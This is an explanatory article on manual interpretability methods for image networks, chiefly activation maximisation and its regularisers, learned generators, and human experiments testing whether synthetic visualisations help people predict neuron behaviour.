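# The limits of manual interpretability methods for neural networks: activation visualisation, neuron attribution and dimensionality reduction

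## What a neuron is and what the three methods ask about it

Activation visualisation, neuron attribution and dimensionality reduction are three families of methods for studying what goes on inside an artificial neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but reading several million numbers reveals very little about why the network labelled one photograph "Labrador retriever" and another "Siberian husky". The three families of methods examine the network's intermediate results instead. Activation visualisation makes a picture of what activates one part of the network, neuron attribution estimates how much that part mattered to a given label, and dimensionality reduction condenses thousands of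 parts into a handful. The methods are manual in the sense that a person has to look at each result and decide what it means.

### Neurons, layers and gradients

A neuron, also called a unit, is one number that the network computes on the way from input to output. The network multiplies each of the neuron's inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In the image networks discussed here, this is usually the rectified linear function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative numbers into zero.

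Suppose a neuron has the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a bias of 0.1. For the inputs 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is positive, so the neuron's value is 0.4. If the first input drops to 0.2, the sum falls to −0.2 and the neuron's value is zero. A neuron's value for a particular set of inputs is its activation. When the activation is high, researchers say that the neuron fires, a term from biology that here means only that the number is large.

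Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its inputs. The layers between the input and the final answer are called hidden layers. A layer's activation space has one axis for each of its neurons, and each input to the network corresponds to a point whose coordinates are those neurons' activations. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is a direction along one axis.

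A gradient is the rate at which one number in the network changes as another changes. Suppose the score for "Labrador retriever" includes the activation of the neuron above multiplied by 3. The gradient of the score with respect to that activation is then 3, so raising the activation from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.3 to the score. The gradient with respect to the input with weight 2 is 3 × 2 = 6 when the neuron's sum is positive. When the sum is negative, this gradient is zero, because a small change in the input leaves the activation at zero. Training uses gradients to improve the weights, while interpretability researchers keep the weights of a trained network fixed and use gradients to study it.

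### The block of activations

An ear can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a detector, at every position in the image. The detector's activations across all positions form a channel. The activations of a convolutional layer therefore form a block whose height and width correspond to positions in the image and whose depth is the number of channels.

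Researchers developed much of the manual toolkit on a single network of this type, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented it as an entry to that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, where it set a new state of the art. It takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and returns probabilities for 1,000 classes. It has 22 layers with weights, and the published table of those layers adds up to about 6.8 million weights, very few by 2026 standards. Most of the network consists of nine modules, in which detectors of different sizes run side by side and their results are stacked into one block. In module 4d, for example, four branches contribute 112, 288, 64 and 64 channels, so the output block is 14 positions high, 14 wide and 528 channels deep, or 103,488 neurons.

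*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes three natural ways to cut such a block. The smallest cut is a single cell, which is one neuron, or one detector at one position. A cut through all the channels at one position gives 528 numbers, which together describe everything the layer detected there. The third cut follows one channel across the whole image and gives a 14 × 14 map of where that detector fired. All the neurons in a channel share the same weights, so people often say "the floppy-ear neuron" when they mean the entire channel.

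Grouping neurons by position hides which detectors mattered at each position, and grouping them by channel hides where each detector fired. Examining neurons individually keeps both kinds of information, but there are far too many to look at. The nine module outputs of InceptionV1 contain about 1.24 million neurons in 5,488 channels.

Most large models today, including current language models, are transformers. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) distinguishes transformers from other networks by their mixture of self-attention and MLP layers. Self-attention moves information between positions in a text, and the MLP layers contain neurons of the kind described above. The positions are a row of words or pieces of words, in place of InceptionV1's grid of places in a picture.

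### Three questions about a neuron

Analysts use activation visualisation to find out what activates a neuron. The simplest way is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep the ones that activate the neuron most strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes looking at the top nine as common practice. The alternative, called activation maximisation, is to synthesise an image that produces a high activation. Both methods produce pictures that describe the neuron's behaviour across many possible inputs, so *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) classifies this kind of explanation as global. The pictures don't show whether the rest of the network uses the neuron.

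Neuron attribution fills that gap by estimating how much the neuron contributed to the network's output on a single input. One simple estimate, used in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. For the neuron in the worked example, this gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 towards "Labrador retriever". On the altered input, where the activation is zero, the contribution is also zero. Applying the same kind of estimate to the image's pixels instead of hidden neurons produces a heatmap called a saliency map. Attribution doesn't show what a neuron detects, so it is of limited use unless someone has already worked that out.

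Dimensionality reduction is a response to the large number of neurons in a network. If forty channels tend to rise and fall together, one number can stand in for all forty with little loss, so the analyst asks what simpler structure the neurons share. The name covers different practices. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses groups of neurons to describe one layer's activations on one image, and another image needs a new set of groups. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes placing a whole collection of inputs on a flat scatter plot so that a person can see whether the classes separate. In both cases, the analyst has to name the groups or clusters that the computation produces.

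### From preferred stimuli to learned features

Nguyen and colleagues trace activation visualisation back to an experiment in the 1950s, in which the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its primary visual cortex. Hubel and Wiesel found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call the images that make a cell fire its preferred stimuli, and they later reported cells further along the visual pathway whose preferred stimuli were faces, or even one particular celebrity.

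In 1986, David Rumelhart and colleagues recognised that hidden units in artificial networks could likewise come to represent important features of a task. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced activation maximisation, which uses gradients to find how to change an image so that a neuron activates more strongly. Hubel and Wiesel could not do this with biological neurons, because computing the gradients requires access to the network's weights.

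Attribution and dimensionality reduction developed alongside activation visualisation, mostly in separate papers. In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* criticised researchers for treating the three methods as "isolated threads" and combined them in a set of interactive diagrams for GoogLeNet, probably the best use of the three together. A reader could see which channels supported a label, a picture of what each channel detects, and a heatmap of where it had fired.

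Two years later the emphasis moved to the connections between neurons. *Zoom in* (Olah, Goh and colleagues, 2020) based a research programme on the claims that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect those features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. Researchers still used the older methods for much of their daily work. A companion article, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, 2020), sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families, from edge detectors to detectors of textures and more complex patterns.

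Research turned to transformers once they became the dominant architecture. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a shift towards tracing how information flows through a model, and states that networks do not usually store one concept in one neuron. The 2018 work had already found that some neurons in GoogLeNet are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, says that neurons and attention heads in language models often have no clear role that a person can state. Many researchers now train a second, smaller network to find directions in activation space that correspond to features.

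The results on InceptionV1 and its contemporaries therefore describe architectures that nobody uses for frontier systems any more, but the methods are less dated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists attribution among the approaches that remain widely used, and says that such simpler methods can sometimes replace a mechanistic analysis altogether.

### Two charges against the toolkit

A common complaint is that these methods leave the analysis to people. A computer computes the gradients, but a person chooses the neurons and settings, studies the pictures and decides on a description. Thurnherr and Riesen write that interpretation "relies on manual work which makes it hard to scale", and add that turning billions of weights and activations into descriptions by hand is hardly feasible even for someone who knows how. The inventors of the 2018 diagrams themselves estimated that it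 would take hours of human auditing to understand the long tail of channels that each affect an output slightly.

The obvious remedy is to automate the analyst's work, and Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024), in *Meta-Models*, describe automated interpretability as a response to how hard the manual methods are to apply even to small, simplified models. But removing the person completely is hard. Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger (2025), in *Neurons to Words*, trained a language model to read the activations of a small digit-recognising network and describe them in English, because existing methods require manual effort. To build the training data, they first inspected the network's first layer, which has eight channels and 1,568 activations, by eye. They chose seven shapes, such as corners and diagonals, based on what they saw, and labelled 100 images of digits by hand. According to *Unboxing the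 Black Box* (2025), the newer search for circuits also requires manual effort.

Critics also say that the toolkit depends on particular architectures. Nguyen and colleagues report that activation maximisation often needs different settings for different architectures, especially when the networks differ in depth, which makes it awkward to compare what two networks have learned. A related worry is that the researchers behind the 2018 diagrams chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", and did not yet know why they were. However, they published code for trying the techniques on other models and argued that the same abstractions would carry over to other kinds of data, with audio clips replacing pictures for a network that processes sound. Both sides may be right, since a procedure can run on almost any network but give readable results on only a few.

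Even if a tool met both objections and ran unattended on every architecture, its users would still have to ask whether what it showed was true of the network. A synthesised image needs constraints to look natural enough to read, and Nguyen and colleagues admit that a shape in such an image may come from the constraints, the network, or both. In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledged recent evidence that many attribution techniques were unreliable. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, a central problem for the whole field is how to tell an accurate account of a model's computation from an artefact of "human-imposed narratives".

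Researchers can sometimes check whether a feature is missing from a synthesised image because of the network or because of the image generator. Nguyen and colleagues describe a case in which researchers synthesised images to make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds. This could have meant that the network didn't need a bird to produce the caption, or that the image generator was bad at drawing birds. The researchers then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and erased the bird with image-editing software. The network's caption for the edited photograph still mentioned a bird.

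## How activation visualisation synthesises an image that excites a neuron

Analysts can learn something about a neuron by collecting the nine photographs that activate it most strongly, but Nguyen and colleagues list four drawbacks to this method. Someone has to record the neuron's activation on a large set of images. The set may lack the most informative images, because any set contains only a small fraction of all possible images. A photograph of a bird on a branch may activate a neuron without showing whether the bird or the branch was responsible. It is also hard to summarise many photographs in one description of the neuron, and the top nine may all show the same kind of thing even if the neuron responds to several kinds.

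Synthesising an image can help show which part of a photograph excites a neuron. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a neuron that fires for a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. If an image built from scratch to activate that neuron also contains grass, the grass is probably part of what the neuron detects. Synthesis also works without the network's training images, which an outsider may not have. However, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) notes that a dataset shows what activates a neuron weakly or moderately as well as strongly, whereas synthesis usually gives a single extreme example.

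### Climbing the gradient

Activation maximisation starts with an image of random pixels and changes it slightly, over and over, to raise the activation of a chosen unit. If a(x) is the unit's activation on the image x, the aim is to find

x* = arg max a(x),

meaning the image x* for which a(x) is as large as possible. At each step the computer calculates the gradient of a(x) with respect to every pixel, which tells it how to change each pixel's colour. It then updates the image:

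xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

The analyst picks the step size ε₁ by trial and error. Each step changes the pixels but not the weights. The analyst stops after a set number of steps or once the activation passes some threshold. The resulting image doesn't necessarily produce the highest possible activation, because the procedure only finds a nearby local maximum.

The target can be one neuron at one position, a whole channel, or all the channels of a layer, which produces the psychedelic pictures known as DeepDream. It can also be one of the classes that the network recognises, in which case the analyst can maximise either the class's raw score or its probability. The network converts the raw scores of all the classes into probabilities that add up to 1, so the easiest way to raise the probability of one class is often to lower the scores of the others, which reveals little about the class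 itself. However, an image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. Nguyen and colleagues favour the logarithm of the probability, while Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images from the raw scores.

The bare algorithm mostly produces noise, whatever the target. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier that differs slightly from AlexNet. CaffeNet labelled the result a bell pepper, but a person sees a mess of high-frequency patterns, meaning colours that change sharply from one pixel to the next. Starting from a real photograph instead can produce an adversarial example, such as an image that still looks like a school bus but that the network labels "ostrich".

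Researchers don't fully understand where the noise comes from. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert attribute much of it to the operations that shrink the block of activations between layers, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies activation maximisation to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image-generating network, and reports clear pictures from its early layers even with a naive version of the method. This fits the explanation, because the gradient for an early layer passes through only a few convolutional blocks, so fewer operations can add noise to it.

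### A regulariser on two pixels

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x), called a regulariser, that grows as the image becomes less natural:

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightnesses x₁ and x₂, and a neuron's activation is 2x₁ + x₂. The gradient is (2, 1) everywhere, so without a regulariser, gradient ascent would brighten both pixels indefinitely.

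Subtracting the penalty 0.5(x₁² + x₂²), which discourages extreme brightness, changes the gradient to (2 − x₁, 1 − x₂), which is zero at (2, 1). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5, the image moves to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.75), then (1.75, 0.875), and continues towards (2, 1). The finished image represents the unit accurately, because its first pixel is twice as bright as its second and the unit gives the first pixel twice the weight.

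Suppose the analyst also wants a smooth image and subtracts a second penalty, 0.5(x₁ − x₂)². The best image is now the one for which

2 − x₁ − (x₁ − x₂) = 0 and 1 − x₂ + (x₁ − x₂) = 0,

and the solution is (5/3, 4/3). The first pixel is only a quarter brighter than the second, although the unit hasn't changed at all. Making the smoothness penalty stronger brings the pixels closer together, until both are near 1.5 and the image looks like a plain patch.

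Someone who sees only the image (5/3, 4/3) can't tell which unit it came from, because a different unit, with activation (5/3)x₁ + (4/3)x₂, gives the same image under the brightness penalty alone. The near-equal pixels could come from near-equal weights, or from a smoothness penalty acting on a unit with less equal weights. With two pixels and known penalties, an analyst could work backwards to the weights 2 and 1, but no comparable calculation is available for a real unit, which depends on tens of thousands of pixels through many nonlinear layers.

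### Smoothing, shaking and starting points

The smoothness penalty in the example is a miniature version of total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels across the whole image. Another approach is to blur the image slightly at every step. Both methods remove real edges along with the noise. For example, a unit with activation x₁ − x₂ detects an edge between two pixels. The brightness penalty alone gives the image (1, −1), and adding the smoothness penalty cuts the contrast to a third, giving (1/3, −1/3). Some researchers therefore use a bilateral filter, which blurs the image but preserves edges, or blur the gradient instead of the image.

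Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step. Noise that excites the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place then excites it less reliably, while an ear or a wheel can still excite the unit after moving a few pixels. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations help a great deal, especially when combined with a penalty on high frequencies.

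These techniques make small patches of the image look natural, but often not the whole image. An image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper but no complete pepper. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible explanations. The network may have learned only local clues, such as shiny green skin. Or it may have learned what a whole pepper looks like, and the method may keep adding fragments because this easily raises the activation when each pixel changes separately.

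Activation maximisation can produce more coherent images when it starts from an average of real photographs instead of random pixels. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) recorded the 4,096 activations in one of CaffeNet's last layers for each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class. They compressed each photograph's activations to 50 numbers and then to two, and grouped the resulting points into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and ran activation maximisation from that blurry average.

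The ten images for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on white, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green ones still on the plant. The images for "grocery store" included rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop from the car park. CaffeNet sometimes assigned a grocery-store image higher confidence for another class, such as "custard apple" or "fig", than for "grocery store". These images are much easier to recognise than earlier ones, but their starting points already contained the colours and rough layout of real photographs. Some of their resemblance to the training set comes from those starting points and is not evidence about the neuron.

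### Waves instead of pixels, and the diversity term

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert changed how the computer stores the image during optimisation. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that cover the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel, and the Fourier transform converts pixels into the strengths and positions of those waves. Their method adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. Broad waves are far stronger than fine ones in natural images, so the method rescales them to count equally. It also separates the colour channels, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs. One step can then change a large, coherent region, and the fine waves that make up noise grow more slowly.

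In theory, changing the coordinates alters the path of the search but not the location of the peaks. The two-pixel problem has a single peak at (2, 1), so an analyst who described the image by its average and contrast would still end up there. The activation of a real unit has many peaks, so a change of coordinates can lead to a different one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether their method only sped up the search or also acted as a hidden regulariser, but they noticed that it reduced high-frequency patterns even without any other regulariser.

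They also found a simple way to get several different images for one unit. They optimise the images together and add a diversity term, which rewards them for being different. For each image, the computer multiplies the activations of every pair of channels in a layer and adds up the products over all positions:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ (channel i at a position × channel j at the same position)

The table of numbers G describes which detectors fire together, and researchers who transfer the style of one painting to another picture use it as a summary of style. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between these tables, added up over all pairs of images:

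C = − Σ (G of image a · G of image b) / (length of G of image a × length of G of image b)

The computer then maximises C along with the activation.

For one channel in GoogLeNet, the ordinary method gave an image with two eyes and downward curves, which looked like the top of a dog's head. Adding the diversity term gave some images without eyes and one with upward curves, so the channel probably detects fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. The term can also mislead, because pushing the images to differ sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes. For another channel, which responds to cats, foxes and cars, the images show that it is polysemantic but not why.

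### Hand-made constraints after 2017

The Fourier method worked well on GoogLeNet but badly on later networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the images it produced for a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images, had far more high-frequency content than real photographs. The paper's own method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average over a large set of photographs and lets the optimisation change only where the waves line up. People recognise objects mainly by that alignment. MACO needs no penalty and only two random transformations, where earlier work had used a dozen. The average strengths still constrain the image to resemble photographs, but fairly weakly.

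*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until its activations are distributed like those of real images, instead of maximising the target neuron's activation. It compares the distributions in each channel of the earlier layers. The real images are photographs of a class or, for a hidden neuron, patches of photographs that activate it. For hidden neurons, the method also gives more weight to activations that contributed to the target neuron, so that grass doesn't appear in the picture merely because animals often stand on it.

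VITAL's images are easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues made class images from ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier, then used CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, to label them. CLIP identified the class of 66.6% of the VITAL images, 12.9% of the MACO images and 6.7% of those made with the 2017 Fourier method, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. But much of this gain may come from the reference photographs. An image that reproduces the activations of real school buses will tend to look like a school bus, even if the network doesn't rely on everything in it.

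### Learned generators

A learned generator constrains the image much more strongly than a penalty on rough pixels does. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used one in deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM). The generator is a second neural network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox, who both worked on DGN-AM, had already trained it to reconstruct photographs from CaffeNet's activations, in competition with a third network trained to distinguish its images from real ones.

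DGN-AM starts with a code, generates an image from it, and feeds the image to the network under study. The gradient then passes back from the target neuron, through the image and the generator, to the code. The method updates the code but not the weights of either network. It looks for the code h that maximises a(G(h)) − R(h), where G(h) is the generator's image and the regulariser R is now a mild penalty on large numbers in the code. It also keeps each number within the range usual for real photographs. Since a small change in the code alters many pixels at once, the images have whole objects and natural colours.

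However, the images generated for one neuron tend to be nearly identical. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, DGN-AM generated close-ups of one plant against a green background, and these closely resembled the nine training photographs with the highest activations. The method thus shared a drawback of dataset examples that synthesis should have avoided.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) addressed this in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* with a method called PPGN, which adds a learned model of which codes are realistic and a little random noise at every step. For "cardoon", PPGN produced images about as varied as an ordinary selection from the training set. For a hidden neuron in AlexNet that earlier researchers had called a face detector, it produced images of human faces, dog faces, the windows of a house, and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch.

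Newer work uses the diffusion models behind commercial image generators. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt for Stable Diffusion until the resulting image strongly activates the chosen neurons. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that representing an image as a prompt loses information, and that the loss is worse for neurons inside a network than for its outputs. It also warns that hand-designed regularisers may introduce their own biases, and proposes guiding a diffusion model directly instead of through a prompt.

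### One update rule for all of them

PPGN came with a formula that covers most of these methods. It treats synthesis as drawing an image at random, with realistic images that excite the neuron being the most likely to come up. Let p(x) be the probability that x occurs as a natural image, and p(y|x) the probability that the network gives to the chosen class y when it sees x. The probability of both together is p(x) × p(y|x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the gradient splits into two parts, and each step becomes

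xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂log p(y|xₜ)/∂xₜ + ε₂ · ∂log p(xₜ)/∂xₜ + random noise of size ε₃

The ε₁ term moves the image towards a higher activation, the ε₂ term moves it towards a generic, realistic image, and the ε₃ term jostles it so that repeated runs give different results. (This is the numbering in the 2019 survey. The PPGN paper swaps ε₁ and ε₂.)

There is no known formula for p(x), so PPGN estimates the gradient of log p(x) with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from its input. If R(x) is the denoised version of x, the difference R(x) − x points towards more realistic images, and dividing it by the variance of the noise used in training gives roughly the gradient. The brightness penalty in the two-pixel example is a very crude version of the same thing, because it pulls every image towards (0, 0) as if natural images clustered there.

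| Method | What changes | ε₁ (activation) | ε₂ (realism) | ε₃ (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | pixels | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on extreme pixels | pixels | 1 | λ, set by hand | 0 |
| DGN-AM | code | 1 | λ, set by hand | 0 |
| PPGN, best version | code | 1 | 0.00001 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

The values for PPGN are tiny, but they affect the images. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues found that a large ε₂ makes the images more generic and less specific to the class. The setting that makes an image look more real can therefore also erase the information the analyst wanted.

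### Did it come from the network or the regulariser?

Researchers on both sides of the debate over learned generators agree that this is a problem. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place the methods on a spectrum from no regulariser to dataset photographs. Methods closer to the photographs produce more realistic pictures but carry a greater risk of misleading correlations. Fel and colleagues avoided learned generators because, they say, using one makes it impossible to separate the two contributions.

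Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested how serious the problem was for DGN-AM. They trained three copies of CaffeNet, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order for the first copy, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. They used the same generator throughout, which had been trained only on ordinary photographs. Even so, the neurons for the altered classes yielded cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, while the neurons for the ordinary classes mostly yielded normal-looking images.

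In another experiment, the researchers asked why DGN-AM often generated close-up textures for some classes and whole objects for others. Only 2% of the training photographs labelled "school bus" were canonical (roughly, showing the whole bus in a standard pose), compared with 31% for "table lamp". When they moved the canonical school bus photographs into their own class and retrained the network, DGN-AM generated an entire bus for that class, with wheels and windows.

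These experiments rule out the worst case, in which the generator's images don't depend on the network at all. But they tested coarse properties shared by a whole class. An analyst who sees a collar on a synthetic dog still can't tell from the picture whether the neuron responds to collars or the generator usually draws dogs with them. DGN-AM also draws the faces of people and animals badly, even for neurons that detect faces.

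Evidence also suggests that the problem goes beyond regularisers. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compared how ordinary networks process synthetic and natural images. If a synthetic image for "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. The paper found that synthetic images activate largely different units. An image can therefore excite the final unit strongly, and even look right, without revealing how the network recognises real cats.

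### What the images have revealed

Synthetic images have nevertheless led to real discoveries, mostly when someone also ran another kind of test. All the cases here involve networks from the mid-2010s.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the method to find bugs. To demonstrate this, they trained CaffeNet on images with swapped colour channels, simulating a programming error that alters every image before the network sees it. The network performs well on the swapped images, so the error might not show up in accuracy figures. It might not show up in heatmaps of which pixels mattered either. But the pictures DGN-AM produced had the swapped colours. The researchers had introduced this bug themselves, and catching an unknown one would be more impressive.

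Surprisingly, the captioning network generated captions about birds on bare branches, even for a photograph from which researchers had erased the bird. Nguyen and colleagues think it had learned a strong association between birds and branches, but they couldn't tell whether the association came from the part that processes images or the part that generates sentences.

In a third case, the network sorted videos into 101 kinds of activity, and the researchers synthesised a 160-frame video for each kind. The frames for a basketball game, for example, looked like basketball but didn't follow on from one another. This could have been a failure of the method, so the researchers shuffled the frames of real videos and ran the network again. It gave much the same labels, which means it was making little use of the order of events. This is probably the strongest case for using activation maximisation,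 because few people would have thought to shuffle the frames if the synthetic videos had not looked disjointed.

Earlier researchers had used photographs to identify a hidden neuron in a scene-recognition network as a detector of television screens. The images DGN-AM synthesised for that neuron also contained people on television.

### The choices that people make

The computer does the optimisation, but a person has already settled a good deal before the first step, and has more to settle afterwards:

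- Which unit to visualise, and whether to maximise one neuron, a channel, a raw class score or a probability.
- Where to start. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* uses the average of 15 photographs because Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune preferred the results to those from 1, 50, 100 or 200.
- Which regularisers to use and how strong to make them. A different architecture often needs different settings.
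- How to transform the image and when to stop. Most images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and then up to 8, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5%.
- How many images to make for each unit, and how different they should be. The ten clusters per class were a choice, and the method would have run equally well with five or twenty.
- What to call the thing in the picture, which is a test of the reader as much as of the method.

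An analyst cannot look up or calculate a correct value for most of these settings. For DGN-AM, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried random combinations of penalty strength, number of steps and step size, and kept the ones that gave the highest-quality images. They had to judge quality by eye, because they found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated a neuron.

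## How well people can read activation visualisations

Eleven years passed between the invention of activation maximisation and the first experiment on whether its images help people understand a hidden neuron. Researchers had mostly judged the images by how natural and recognisable they looked, which reveals little about whether a person who studies them learns what the neuron does. The experiments since 2020 have asked people to predict a neuron's behaviour instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation in the same spirit:

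usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The second term matters because people can sometimes guess well without seeing any explanation at all.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two photographs and asked which one activates a particular channel of InceptionV1 more strongly. Reference images appeared beside the pair, usually nine that strongly activate the channel and nine that give it very low activations. Some trials used synthetic references made with the 2017 Fourier method. Others used ImageNet photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline.

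Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, the baseline. With no references they scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so synthetic images improved accuracy by about 32 percentage points and photographs by about 42. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the answer, they recognised it in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs.

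The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 channels. With the same eighteen references, participants scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs, nearly double the gap in the first experiment. Many publications show just one strongly activating image per neuron. In that format, participants scored 65% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs, so extra references helped much more when they were photographs.

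Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the 13 lay participants and the ten experts (p = 0.44). An experiment of this size could miss a small difference, but people don't need to know how convolutional networks work to do the task. The researchers also tested the common suspicion that published images make the method look better than it is because someone has picked the clearest neurons. Nine of the channels in the first experiment were hand-picked for being easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen channels, but the difference wasn't significant.

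Participants' opinions of the synthetic images varied widely. Their average rating of how well the images explained a set of photographs was neutral, and a few found the images exhausting to understand. The researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly, and couldn't say how the participants had done it. This is a reason for caution about even the good scores, because a person can match colours or textures without being able to describe what the channel detects, and an analyst needs that description.

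One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, since the two images in the question were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that analysts mainly want to know how a network handles natural images. They add that supporters of synthesis had claimed it shows more precisely what a neuron responds to, and that any such precision should have helped here. They acknowledge that they tested only one synthesis method, with settings that could have been tuned further, on one kind of task.

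### Why these scores are an upper bound

Borowski and colleagues made the choice easy by using photographs with very different activations. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each one activated a given channel. In trials with nine references of each kind, the correct answer came from the top 110 and the wrong answer from the bottom 20. They measured activations before the rectified linear function, so the wrong answer's activation could be far below zero.

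Suppose a channel's activation ranges from −3 to 5, and most photographs fall between −1 and 1. A participant who has noticed only that the channel responds to stripes can probably tell a photograph at 4.5 from one at −2.8. An analyst who wants to know how the channel responds to ordinary photographs has to tell 0.9 from 0.3, and knowing about the stripes may not help with that. The references also come from the extremes, so the participant is tested on the same part of the range that the references illustrate.

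Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how much people's scores depend on using extreme query photographs. They kept the same references but took the two query photographs from less extreme parts of the unit's activation range, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, but scores with synthetic references fell almost to chance. Scores with photographs as references also dropped sharply, and kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. They tested two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP's method.

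The harder task might be unfair if a unit responds strongly to one thing and moderately to something else. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the activations and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a unit that responds to several things at different strengths could also produce a smooth curve.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

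If synthetic images separate what excites a neuron from what merely appears alongside it, people who have seen them should be better at predicting how the neuron's response changes when someone hides part of a photograph.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the channel more strongly. For a channel that detects dogs' heads, that would be the copy with the head still visible.

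The researchers recruited fifty online workers for each of five conditions. Participants scored 67% with synthetic references and 60% with none. They scored between 66% and 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Synthetic images therefore helped about as much as photographs on this task, although their supporters had expected them to help more. Carelessness doesn't explain the low scores, because the paper's two first authors took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

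People could score 60% without references because some rules for guessing work for almost any channel. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden gives 63%, as does always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area, such as blue sky. The references therefore added only about four points to what a person could score by following either rule, without knowing anything about the channel.

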